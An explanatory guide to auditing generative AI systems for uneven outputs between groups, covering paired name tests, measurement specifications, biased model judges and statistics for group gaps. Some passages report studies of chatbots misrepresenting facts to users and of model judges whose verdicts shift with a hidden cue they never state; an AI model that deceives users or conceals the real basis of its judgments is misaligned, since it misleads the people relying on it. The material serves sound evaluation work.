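# Auditing generative AI for uneven outputs, from training data to the deployed product

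## What uneven outputs are and where they can arise

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in answer to a request. Most text systems run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous collection of writing until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Companies and public bodies use these models to answer customers, sort job applications and explain official letters. Two people who ask for the same thing do not always get equally good answers. An audit for uneven outputs tests and documents how large such differences are, whom they affect and, where possible, how they arise.

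### One request through a chatbot

Suppose an online shop wants a chatbot to handle complaints. It rents a model from an AI company instead of training one, and builds a product around it. This makes the AI company the developer and the shop the deployer. A customer, Amina, writes that her parcel came nine days late and asks for the delivery fee back.

The shop's software first puts a system prompt in front of Amina's message. This prompt contains standing instructions, usually hidden from the customer, on tone, forbidden topics and when to offer money. A memory component adds what the shop has stored about Amina, perhaps two earlier complaints. A retrieval component searches the shop's documents and adds the passages that best match her wording, ideally the page on late deliveries. The model processes all this as one long text and generates a reply. A filter then lets the reply pass, blocks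 it or replaces it with a stock sentence, and the app displays the result. If the shop has connected the chatbot to its payment system, the chatbot may also issue a refund or voucher, hand Amina over to a member of staff, or take no further action.

If Emma makes the same complaint as Amina, she may fare better for largely unrelated reasons. The model may have learned from its training text to reply more warmly to people with names like hers. Amina may have written in Arabic, and the search missed a policy page that exists only in English. Or the replies may have been equally good, but a staff member who read them later paid only Emma.

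Control over these parts, and sight of them, is split between several parties:

| Part | Who controls it | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer |
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets) | Developer | Developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them |
| System prompt | Deployer | Deployer |
| Retrieval and memory | Deployer | Deployer; the customer may see some stored facts |
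| Filter | Developer, deployer or both | Whoever runs it; the customer meets only the refusal |
| Displayed answer | Deployer | Deployer and the customer concerned |
| Action taken | Deployer and its staff | Deployer; the customer sees her own case |

No party sees every row. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that, for deployed AI in general, internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss. Amina sees the least. She sees only her own answer, not Emma's, so nothing in her conversation can reveal that the two differ.

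### Forms of outcome variance

Outcome variance means differences in what a system produces for requests that are alike in every respect that should matter. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot the same complaint about a late parcel a hundred times as Amina and a hundred times as Emma, and records the voucher offered each time. If Emma averages €10 and Amina €7, there is a gap in the average result. If both average €10, but Emma gets €10 every time while Amina gets €20 half the time and nothing the other half, the gap is in consistency. Both of these are group gaps. If both women's vouchers vary between nothing and €20 in the same way, the chatbot has run-to-run variation, which is poor service but not a group gap.

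If Y is the value of the voucher, a gap in averages means E[Y | Amina] ≠ E[Y | Emma], and a gap in consistency means Var(Y | Amina) ≠ Var(Y | Emma). When the value varies from run to run by the same amount for both names, the two variances are equal and above zero.

A model can be equally accurate on average for two groups but less consistent for one of them. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had one model reword questions as if a member of one of four groups were asking, then had a small open model answer them by predicting people's income bracket from census-style records. Accuracy was 70 percent both for questions in the style of white women and for those in the style of white men, but the score for variability within the group was 0.04 for the women and 0.11 for the men. Questions in the style of Black women had the lowest accuracy, at 60 percent, and the highest variability,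 at 0.28. A model's imitation of how a group talks is an unreliable substitute for real users, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the difference between accuracy and consistency than for measuring what users experience.

A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a small Llama model gave more consistent answers in Thai than in English across 30 runs. But its accuracy in Thai was close to chance, the lowest of any language tested, because it gave nearly every question the same answer.

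The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, which surprises people who expect software to repeat itself. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model, both now old models. The wording still overlapped heavily, so customers would hardly notice many of the changes. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer.

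Some of this apparent randomness has an ordinary cause. According to *Dating the Model* (2026), repeated runs gave identical outputs once the researchers fixed the current date, which a system prompt can insert without the tester noticing, though differences in hardware or runtime environment can still change results. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) lists chained model calls and inconsistent retrieved data as further sources of variation in a whole product. If the shop edits its delivery page at noon, Amina's morning answer and Emma's afternoon answer may differ for that reason alone.

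### When a difference is wanted

The definition depends on the words "should matter", because a chatbot that ignored relevant facts about its customers would score perfectly on evenness but serve people badly. For example, a customer who says she uses a screen reader should get an answer without a table, and a customer whose country gives buyers longer to return goods should be told about the longer period.

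Many fairness tests don't allow for cases where groups should be treated differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models) and found that 32 rested on the assumption that groups should get the same treatment. One of their own questions is whether a clothing shop that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads may apply the ban to a job applicant's baseball cap, or to a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the right answer treats the two differently. Their question sets pair such cases with ones where equal treatment is correct, because a model that drew distinctions everywhere would be no improvement.

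Newer models still tend to treat groups identically by default. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models on the value-based half of that material. Prompting a model to decide whether group membership was relevant before answering beat the other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. They take this as a sign that models often use equal treatment as a shortcut rather than being unable to tell the cases apart.

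Reasonable people disagree about which cases warrant a difference. Some of these questions, for example, ask whether an occupation should make a special effort to recruit Black Americans. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such items reflect values a user may reject. The same is true of any audit, because an uneven result proves unfairness only together with a stated view of what should have been equal. The auditor should write that view down before looking at the results.

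### What a difference does to people

The kind of harm an unwanted difference causes affects how it can be measured. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) supplies three categories of harm that much of the later work uses.

An allocative difference is an unequal share of money, opportunities or other resources, as when Emma gets the refund and Amina does not. A representational difference is a difference in how the output portrays groups, through what *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) calls stereotypes, demeaning language or erasure. If the shop's staff ask the model for sample complaints to train new colleagues, and every abusive customer in them has a foreign name, the portrayal is uneven even though nobody has lost a refund. A quality-of-service difference means that the system works less well for some users. Amina may get her money, but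 only after rewording the request three times. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) counts such extra effort as a harm in itself.

The categories overlap. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) collects evidence that models perform worse for speakers of non-standard dialects on tasks from translation to question answering, and warns that weaker tools at work can lead to lower wages.

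US discrimination law makes a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes both. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A system prompt that ruled out refunds for customers with Arabic names would be a crude example. Disparate impact means that a rule disproportionately harms one group without mentioning any group. For example, if the shop gave refunds only to customers who cited the correct clause of its policy in English, people who write in other languages would lose out.

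As a rule of thumb, US enforcement agencies treat a group's selection rate in hiring as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer invites 60 of every 100 men to interview, inviting fewer than 48 of every 100 women would fall below that threshold. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh et al., 2024) explains that a disparity can still be lawful if it serves a business objective, unless a less discriminatory method would serve that objective equally well.

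Language models fit this scheme badly. With older algorithms, lawyers often took disparate treatment to mean using race or sex as an input, which a company could avoid by deleting that column from the data. A chat message has no such column to delete, because a name, a dialect or a mention of a mosque is part of the text, and the model may respond to it without being instructed to.

### Who audits, and with what access

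An audit checks a system against a stated question or standard and leaves a record that others can examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their relationship to the organisation being audited. Internal auditors work for the organisation, external auditors are independent but hired by it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have no contract with it. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "third party" for independent auditors even when the company being audited pays them, so readers should check who paid for a "third-party audit".

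What an auditor can find depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the outputs. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car and regard it as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the evidence comes from the actual system. Logs add real customers' conversations, retrieved passages and blocked replies, though a shop rarely knows its customers' ethnicity or religion. With the weights, an auditor can study the model's internal workings. Training data can show that a language or group hardly appears, but it cannot establish how the product behaves, since developers can train very different models on the same data.

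Definitions of these access levels vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data in "white-box" access, the fullest kind, while Cen and Alur usually leave it out. In the chatbot's case, access is also split between two organizations. The shop can show an auditor its logs and system prompt, but not the model's weights, which it does not hold. Outsiders mostly have none of these, and Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

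### From fictitious résumés to paired prompts

The main tool for outputs-only work is older than language models. Economists who wanted to know whether employers discriminate had trouble using ordinary statistics, because two workers who look alike in a survey may look different to an employer. So researchers sent matched pairs of people, one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. These audit studies were expensive. The paired applicants were never identical, and they knew the study's purpose, which could affect their behaviour.

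Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, tested employers with written applications instead of people, as a few small British studies had done before. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They assigned names to the résumés at random, half of them distinctively white and half distinctively African American according to birth records. Applicants with white names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African American names about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference. It was harder to tell whether the names conveyed only race or social class as well. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little sign of a class effect.

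A paired test of an AI system applies the same logic by using two requests that are identical except for one attribute. In one respect, this is easier than testing an employer, who would become suspicious on receiving the same résumé twice under different names. If a chatbot's memory is off, an auditor can send it the same complaint a thousand times under the names Amina and Emma.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a test at Observe.AI, a firm in the call-centre business. Eighteen models graded human agents on 3,000 real transcripts, then graded them again after the agent's name, manner of speaking or past scores had been changed. Between 5.4 and 13.0 percent of the yes-or-no judgments flipped. That rate counts flips in both directions and needs to be compared with the rate when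 unaltered transcripts are graded twice. A grader that answered yes at random 95 percent of the time would flip in 9.5 percent of pairs even if it treated every group the same.

### Why tests for classifiers do not carry over

Those call-centre judgments were easy to count. A classifier, which sorts cases into fixed classes such as "invite" and "reject", also has outputs that are easy to count. Most established fairness measures assume that the system being audited is a classifier. The best known, demographic parity, requires "yes" to be equally likely for both groups, or P(yes | group A) = P(yes | group B). This measure still works when a company uses a language model as a classifier, the case that *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses.

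The shop's chatbot replies in free text rather than with a yes or no. Suppose Amina receives three courteous paragraphs and a link to a form, while Emma receives two curt lines and a promise of a refund within the week. Neither reply is "correct". An auditor could count refunds, but many conversations end in advice or an apology instead of a decision. Zollo and colleagues add that real conversations run over several turns, which a test with single questions does not reproduce, and that deployers can change a model's settings after the test.

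A refusal is also a result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) object in *Position* that many audits discard refusals as missing data. If the shop's filter blocks Amina's message more often than Emma's, an audit that scores only completed answers will leave out the cases in which Amina was worse off.

Auditors have to turn text into numbers before they can compare groups. They can count keywords, ask people to rate the replies or use another language model as a judge. The numbers depend on these choices and on the prompts. Vladimirova and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about one small model when they switched from story-writing prompts to office memos.

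## How a concern is turned into a reported figure

An employee of the online shop says that the chatbot "is worse to people with Arabic names". That claim is too vague to test. "Worse" could mean fewer refunds, colder replies or more questions before an answer, and a chatbot might do badly on one of these and well on the rest. To report a gap of, say, four percentage points, an auditor first has to decide what "worse" means and make a dozen other practical choices. Other sensible choices might have produced a gap of one point or ten.

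In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) sort these choices using a sentence with four blanks: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. For the shop, an auditor might measure the gap between two groups of customers (amount) in correct handling (concept) across conversations (instances) about delivery problems (population). Chouldechova and her co-authors, all at Microsoft Research, argue that the amount, instances and population deserve as much attention as the concept, whose vagueness had been the main complaint of critics of AI testing.

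### Defining the concept

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels in getting from a word such as "biased" to a number. The background concept is everything people might mean by the word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can see. Instruments are the procedures for applying that definition, such as instructions for raters and rules for adding up their scores. Measurements are the numbers those procedures produce.

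Their example is text that demeans social groups. They pick three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and use earlier research to list patterns that mark such text, for instance likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. Raters count how often each pattern occurs in an answer, and the counts add up to a score. A colleague might object that the list leaves out slurs. Disabled people might want to add being called "inspirational". Neither objection requires knowledge of software. It therefore helps to write the definition down before building anything, because the people affected can challenge a definition much more easily than a scoring program.

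Wallach and her co-authors think that many AI researchers skip the step of defining precisely what they want to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to use their own ideas of what counted, and could disagree on whether to include a true generalisation about a group.

A finished instrument also needs checking. Scores for demeaning text should roughly match those from another trusted instrument that measures the same thing (convergent validity), but they shouldn't just duplicate scores for hostile text in general (discriminant validity). If demeaning text is known to cause complaints, higher scores should go with more complaints (hypothesis validity).

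For the shop, a workable definition might be that the chatbot handles a complaint correctly if it states the policy that applies and offers the refund whenever the policy grants one. This leaves out tone, so an auditor who cares about tone needs a second definition and a second figure.

### Unit, population and estimand

The unit is what the auditor counts, such as answers, conversations or decisions. Suppose Emma gets a correct answer to her first message, while Amina gets one only to her third. If the auditor counts answers, Emma's success rate is 100 percent and Amina's is 33 percent. If the auditor counts conversations, both women succeed. Their results are also equal if the auditor counts decisions and both receive their money. Amina's extra effort is a quality-of-service difference, and only the count of answers shows it.

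The population is the set of cases that the figure should describe. It could be everything customers normally send or only messages written to provoke the system. Testers call the deliberate search for bad outputs red teaming. It helps find faults, but Chouldechova and colleagues warn in their 2024 framework that using red-teaming prompts to estimate everyday stereotyping would give a figure that is far too high.

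A product that has not launched has no everyday messages to sample. Another chatbot's logs do not solve this, because what customers type depends on what the chatbot has just told them. Auditors therefore often have a language model play the customer, but Wallach and colleagues caution that the simulated customer needs careful validation.

The estimand puts these decisions into one exact quantity. Let p(x, n) be the probability that the chatbot handles complaint x correctly when the customer's name is n. The gap is then

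Δ = E[p(x, Emma) − p(x, Amina)],

averaged over complaints x drawn from the population. The mix of complaints matters a great deal. Say the gap is 2 points for late parcels and 20 points for disputes over damaged goods. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a gap of 11 points. If disputes make up only a tenth of real complaints, the gap across the shop's customers is 3.8 points. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions.

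The auditor then needs test cases (the complaints to send), usually a simulated user to keep the conversation going, and a judge to read the transcripts. The judge marks them using a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for applying them. A scoring rule converts the judge's marks into a verdict on each conversation, and the reported figure is the average of these verdicts.

### How far the instruments can move a figure

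In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) changed these instruments one at a time to see how each change affected the result. ASSERT is a Microsoft program, published in August 2026, that runs an audit from a written measurement specification. Their main study examined deception in conversation, and they did not compare groups of users.

The researchers defined deception as misrepresenting something that matters to the user, and checked for it against facts and documents supplied with the scenario. They left intent out of the definition because a transcript does not reveal it. Six of their rubric's ten criteria covered behaviour that should never occur, such as inventing evidence, and the other four covered behaviour that the situation may call for, such as admitting uncertainty. A conversation complied only if it passed every criterion that applied.

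The test cases combined the six forbidden behaviours with four situations, in which the user relies on the answer, states something false, challenges a contradiction or asks for an official account. Each combination had five scenarios, for a total of 120. xAI's Grok-4.3 played the user over six turns with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the system under test. GPT-5.5 also served as the judge. The compliance rate was 82 percent.

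| What the researchers changed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same judge read the same transcripts five more times | 81–83% |
| Nothing: three new sets of conversations from the same scenarios | 82–87% |
| Looked at each of the four situations separately | 77–87% |
| GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Grok-4.3 | above 90% |
| Judge: Opus-4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3, on identical transcripts | 80%, 82% or 95% |
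| Evidence the judge needed before flagging a fault: less or more | about 80% or above 90% |

The repeat runs ranged from 82 to 87 percent, so the researchers treat changes smaller than that spread as run-to-run variation. Three repeats are not many for estimating noise, but the 15-point gap between judges cannot come from variation in the conversations, since every judge read the same ones. The rise with a different simulated user is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.5 may have behaved better with that user, or the user may have given it fewer chances to go wrong.

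Similar totals can also hide disagreement. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus-4.7 differed by only two points overall, yet they gave different verdicts on 26 of the 120 conversations. Of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. Opus-4.7 more often flagged small concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. When asked for one overall verdict without the ten criteria, both judges reported 84 percent but still disagreed on 20 conversations.

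The researchers then tested three systems on the same scenarios and had all three judges score each one:

| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus-4.7 | Rate for Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus-4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first, second or last depending on the judge. GPT-5.5 flagged 43 of the 120 conversations with Opus-4.7, while Opus-4.7 itself flagged four. Favouritism towards its own output might explain part of the difference, but requiring stronger evidence before flagging a conversation would have a similar effect, and the totals alone are not enough to separate the two.

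The number of criteria in the rubric also affects the rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags each criterion with probability α, and one flag is enough to fail a conversation. With k criteria and independent errors, a faultless conversation fails with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. If α is 2 percent, a perfect system would pass about 90 percent of conversations with five criteria and 82 percent with ten. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but splitting one criterion into several can still lower the score without any change in the system.

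Not every subject is this sensitive. In a check on how systems handle users in crisis, changing how the behaviour was provoked moved the rate by more than 30 points. The same pattern was weaker for representation of disabled people, the additional subject closest to a fairness audit. In a test of whether systems infer sensitive attributes, no change the researchers plotted moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points.

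### What carries over to group gaps

One advantage of a group gap over a compliance rate is that an error affecting both groups' rates equally can cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. If a lenient judge raises Emma's rate from 82 to 95 percent and Amina's from 78 to 91, the gap is still four points. The 15-point shift between judges in the deception study therefore does not imply that a group gap would move by 15 points.

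The cancelling fails when the judge makes different errors for different groups. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the algebra for comparisons between two AI systems, and it works equally well for two groups of customers. Let p be the true share of conversations that the chatbot handles correctly. Let t be the share of those that the judge marks as correct, and f the share of badly handled conversations that it also marks as correct. The auditor then sees, on average,

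observed rate = t·p + f·(1 − p).

If t and f are the same for both groups, the observed gap equals (t − f) times the true gap, so it keeps its direction but shrinks. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. If t and f differ between groups, the judge can produce a gap where none exists. In their example, both true rates are 50 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time for each group, yet the observed rates are 46 and 60 percent. These rates result if t and f are 0.76 and 0.16 for one group, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. Reporting that a judge is "80 percent accurate for both groups" would therefore not protect against this error.

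A very lenient judge can also hide a real gap. In the deception study, the three systems were within 4 points of each other when Grok-4.3 was the judge, but up to 32 points apart when GPT-5.5 was.

### Judges that treat groups differently

There is good evidence that judges make uneven errors. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven models choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in 15 languages. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models did little better than guessing. When only one answer was in English, most judges leaned towards it if the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, some still preferred the English answer and others preferred the non-English one. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports inconsistent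 verdicts on the same material in different languages. An auditor who compares Amina's conversation in Arabic with Emma's in English could easily mistake such errors for a fault in the chatbot.

Dialect causes similar problems within English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models' agreement with human preferences was 4 percent lower on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English, and they often gave the African American Language versions lower scores.

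A judge may also reproduce one group's opinions about what is rude or offensive. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open models with human raters who had scored the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They looked at the whole spread of ratings within each group, because two groups can have the same average while one is moderate and the other is split between extremes. With no instructions about whose view to take, the models matched white and college-educated raters best. Telling instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use, to answer as a member of a particular group tended to move their ratings further from those of minority groups.

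Other known faults seem unrelated to groups but can produce a gap between them if the groups' outputs differ in the relevant respect. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists sensitivity to the order of the answers, a preference for long answers and a preference for the judge's own writing. A judge that favors long answers would rate Amina's three courteous paragraphs above Emma's two curt lines, even though only Emma was promised a refund.

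The judge's explanations may not reveal the problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of answers made-up dates, 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the dates. On factual explanations, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards whichever answer carried the recent date. On creative writing, it shifted Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points. The date never appeared in either model's stated reasons. These models are old, but the experiment is still a good reason to remove names and other labels from transcripts before a judge reads them, although removing the customer's dialect or language is much harder.

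### Wording and test questions

How an auditor asks the question can change the size of a group gap even when the texts stay the same. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated the tweets separately, they gave the standard versions better scores on almost every trait, but the differences were mostly small to moderate. When they saw both versions together, the differences usually grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean difference divided by the spread of the differences) rose by about 52 percent. Additional versions of Llama did not show the increase consistently, so the effect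 depends on the model.

An audit of hiring software should therefore test the system the way the employer uses it. If the system ranks applicants against each other, scoring them one at a time may understate the gap.

If a model favours one dialect in half the pairs and the other dialect in the rest, the differences can cancel, giving an average gap of zero. Kondapally and colleagues also report the average size of the difference regardless of its direction. Like the flip rate in the call-centre test, this figure includes run-to-run variation.

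Auditors often use a language model to write the test questions. Zollo and colleagues showed in 2024, using small models that are now outdated, how much the choice of that model can matter. They had seven models write 1,000 hostile question templates each, inserted "women" as the target and put the questions to four chatbots. An automatic classifier scored the replies for toxicity. Across all seven question-writing models, Llama-3-8B looked like the worst of the four chatbots, but an auditor who had used only Mistral-7B's questions would have concluded that it was the best.

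The models that wrote the attacks also ran with different hand-tuned settings, so more than the model changed between runs. The experiment measured hostility about women but had no matching test about men, so it could compare chatbots but not how they treated the two groups. Still, a deployer choosing a chatbot on this evidence would have faced that reversal.

In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues placed one, three or five exchanges about school mathematics or medicine before the hostile question, this time about gay people. Without these exchanges, the larger of two Gemma chatbots produced fewer toxic replies than the smaller one. With them, it produced more, though the effect varied with the topic and the attack writer. The exchanges were ready-made rather than a real dialogue with the chatbot under test, so this is only a first step towards realistic conditions. The experiment about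 women also counted a reply as toxic at a score of 0.2, while this one did so only above 0.5. Both cut-offs may be reasonable, but readers can't tell from the final percentages alone that they differ.

### Choosing the test that flatters

This freedom makes it possible to choose a test for the result it will give. Zollo and colleagues use the term d-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, which they take from a 2024 paper by Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Yasmine Hall. It means arriving at a fairness test that makes a system look unbiased when it is biased in real use.

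An auditor with three judges, two simulated users, two standards of evidence and three sets of questions can choose among 36 possible audits. The auditor could run all of them and publish the smallest gap without making a false statement. Using the deception figures, a company selling Grok-4.3 could advertise a compliance rate of 97 percent, while a competitor could announce a rate of 50 percent from the same 120 conversations.

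A team can skew a reported figure in its system's favour without intending to. After a bad result, it will look for mistakes in the test, adjust the prompts and run it again, but it tends to stop once the result is good. Each adjustment may be sensible in itself, but together they favour the system. A critic who wants a scandal has the same freedom to adjust and rerun the test, so an alarming figure from an outsider deserves the same scrutiny as a reassuring one from the developer.

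### Publishing and varying the specification

The first defence is to publish the measurement specification: the definition, the test cases or the recipe for generating them, the exact models in every role, their settings, the rubric and the scoring rule. Zollo and colleagues also ask for the code and prompts. Someone who doubts the result can then change one item and run the audit again. Settling the specification before seeing any results also makes it harder to choose one because it gives a preferred figure.

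A fragile figure is still fragile after publication, however. To make figures more robust, Fogliato and colleagues recommend a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run several defensible specifications and report all the results. Researchers should vary the instruments but keep the definition fixed, since otherwise the figures may differ simply because they measure different things. Much of this takes little extra work, because a second judge can assess stored transcripts without any new conversations.

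Their rule of thumb for comparing systems is to treat a difference as decisive only if it is at least as large as the shift that reasonable changes to the specification produce. An auditor comparing groups should apply this rule to the gap between them. Suppose three judges put Emma's rate at 80, 82 and 95 percent, but find gaps of 4, 5 and 3 points between her and Amina. Emma's rate is uncertain, but the gap is fairly stable. If the gaps were 4, −1 and 9 points, the auditor could not say who fares worse. A significance test on any one judge's verdicts would not reveal this disagreement, because it deals with chance in the sample and takes the verdicts as given.

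The weak point is the choice of alternatives, because someone who wants to make a system look good can pick three lenient judges as easily as one. Even models chosen honestly can make related errors when they write the cases, play the user and judge the result. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, all 23 models matched college-educated raters better than raters with a high-school education, so agreement among such judges would be weak evidence that they were right.

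So an auditor also needs human verdicts on a sample of conversations from each group. Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system, and an audit of group gaps should also report them separately for each group. The auditor can then use those error rates to correct each group's observed rate: p = (observed rate − f) / (t − f). In the example above, this changes 46 and 60 percent to 50 and 50. The correction depends on the accuracy of the human verdicts, and raters from different groups may disagree on questions such as politeness. The auditor then has to state whose judgment counts as correct, and should record in the specification who the raters were.

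## How a group gap is told from random variation

Even if the judge made no mistakes, a measured gap could be due to chance. Suppose the shop's auditor sends the same 100 complaints under each name, and the chatbot handles 82 correctly for Emma and 78 for Amina. Another 100 complaints, or the same 100 sent an hour later, might give a gap of nine points or put Amina ahead. Before calling the four-point difference a group gap, the auditor has to work out how large a difference chance alone could easily produce.

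### Where the variation comes from

It helps to split each score into parts. For request i, sent in group version g (as Emma or as Amina) for the r-th time, the score is

Y = μ + a(i) + b(g) + c(i, g) + e(i, g, r).

Here μ is the overall mean, and a(i) is higher for easy requests than for hard ones. The average effect of the name is b(g). The term c(i, g) is how that effect varies by request. For instance, the name might matter in a dispute over damaged goods but not in one over a late parcel. The last term, e, is run-to-run variation.

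When the auditor subtracts Amina's score from Emma's on the same complaint, μ and a(i) cancel, because the complaint is equally hard under either name. This is the main benefit of a paired test. The difference then contains only the average gap, the gap's variation from request to request, and the random variation of each run.

Variance measures how widely numbers scatter: it is their average squared distance from their mean. Let T² be the variance of the true gap across requests, and S² the variance between runs of the same message. With n paired requests and R runs of each version,

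variance of the estimated gap = (T² + 2S²/R) / n.

The 2 is there because both versions have run-to-run variation. The square root of the result is the standard error, and about 95 percent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true gap. With invented values of 0.02 for T² and 0.1 for S², the formula gives:

| Requests | Runs of each version | Messages sent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
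| 100 | 1 | 200 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |

Extra requests shrink both parts of the formula, but extra runs of the same requests shrink only the second. With 100 requests, the standard error can't fall below 1.4 points however often the auditor resends them, because resending them only shows more precisely how the chatbot treats those 100 complaints.

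Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, split the variance of a single model's test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from run-to-run variation. In one of his examples, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation was usually larger. On a coding test of 164 questions, comparing two typical models question by question and averaging several answers to each question reduced the smallest significant difference between them from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

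Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variation. At that setting, a model that would otherwise select Emma's résumé 51 percent of the time and Amina's 49 percent may select Emma's every time, so the audit measures a different system from the one people use.

The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. Treating fifty rewordings of one complaint as fifty separate complaints makes the result look too precise. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. To correct for this, it calculates the error by resampling whole questions, each with all its rewordings.

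The formula leaves out anything the auditor keeps fixed, although it may still affect the gap. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends generalizability theory, which estimates a separate variance for each such factor and then predicts how precise other designs would be. The judge is one of these factors, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test questions cannot reduce the variance that comes from the choice of judge.

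### Four hundred résumés

In an invented example, an employer's model screens 400 résumés, each sent once under the name Emma and once under the name Amina. It selects 240 under Emma and 220 under Amina, a gap of 5 percentage points.

| | Selects Amina | Rejects Amina |
|---|---|---|
| **Selects Emma** | 200 | 40 |
| **Rejects Emma** | 20 | 140 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 60 résumés for which the decision changed with the name and sets aside the 340 for which it did not. If the name made no difference, each change would be equally likely to favour Emma or Amina, and a 40 to 20 split, or a more uneven one, would occur only about once in a hundred times. This frequency is the p-value, about 0.01. It is not the probability that the model is fair. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well,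 runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points.

An unpaired test treats the same figures as if 800 different people had applied, and gives a p-value of about 0.15. It is the wrong test for this audit because it allows for the possibility that the Emmas happened to have better résumés, which the design has ruled out. It would be a reasonable starting point for the employer's records of real applicants, where the Emmas and Aminas are different people.

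The selection ratio is 55 percent divided by 60 percent, or 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. This is consistent with the result of McNemar's test, because the ratio measures the size of the name's effect and the p-value concerns whether there was any effect. The model passed over 20 more people in every 400 when they were called Amina, and a statistical test can't settle whether that is tolerable.

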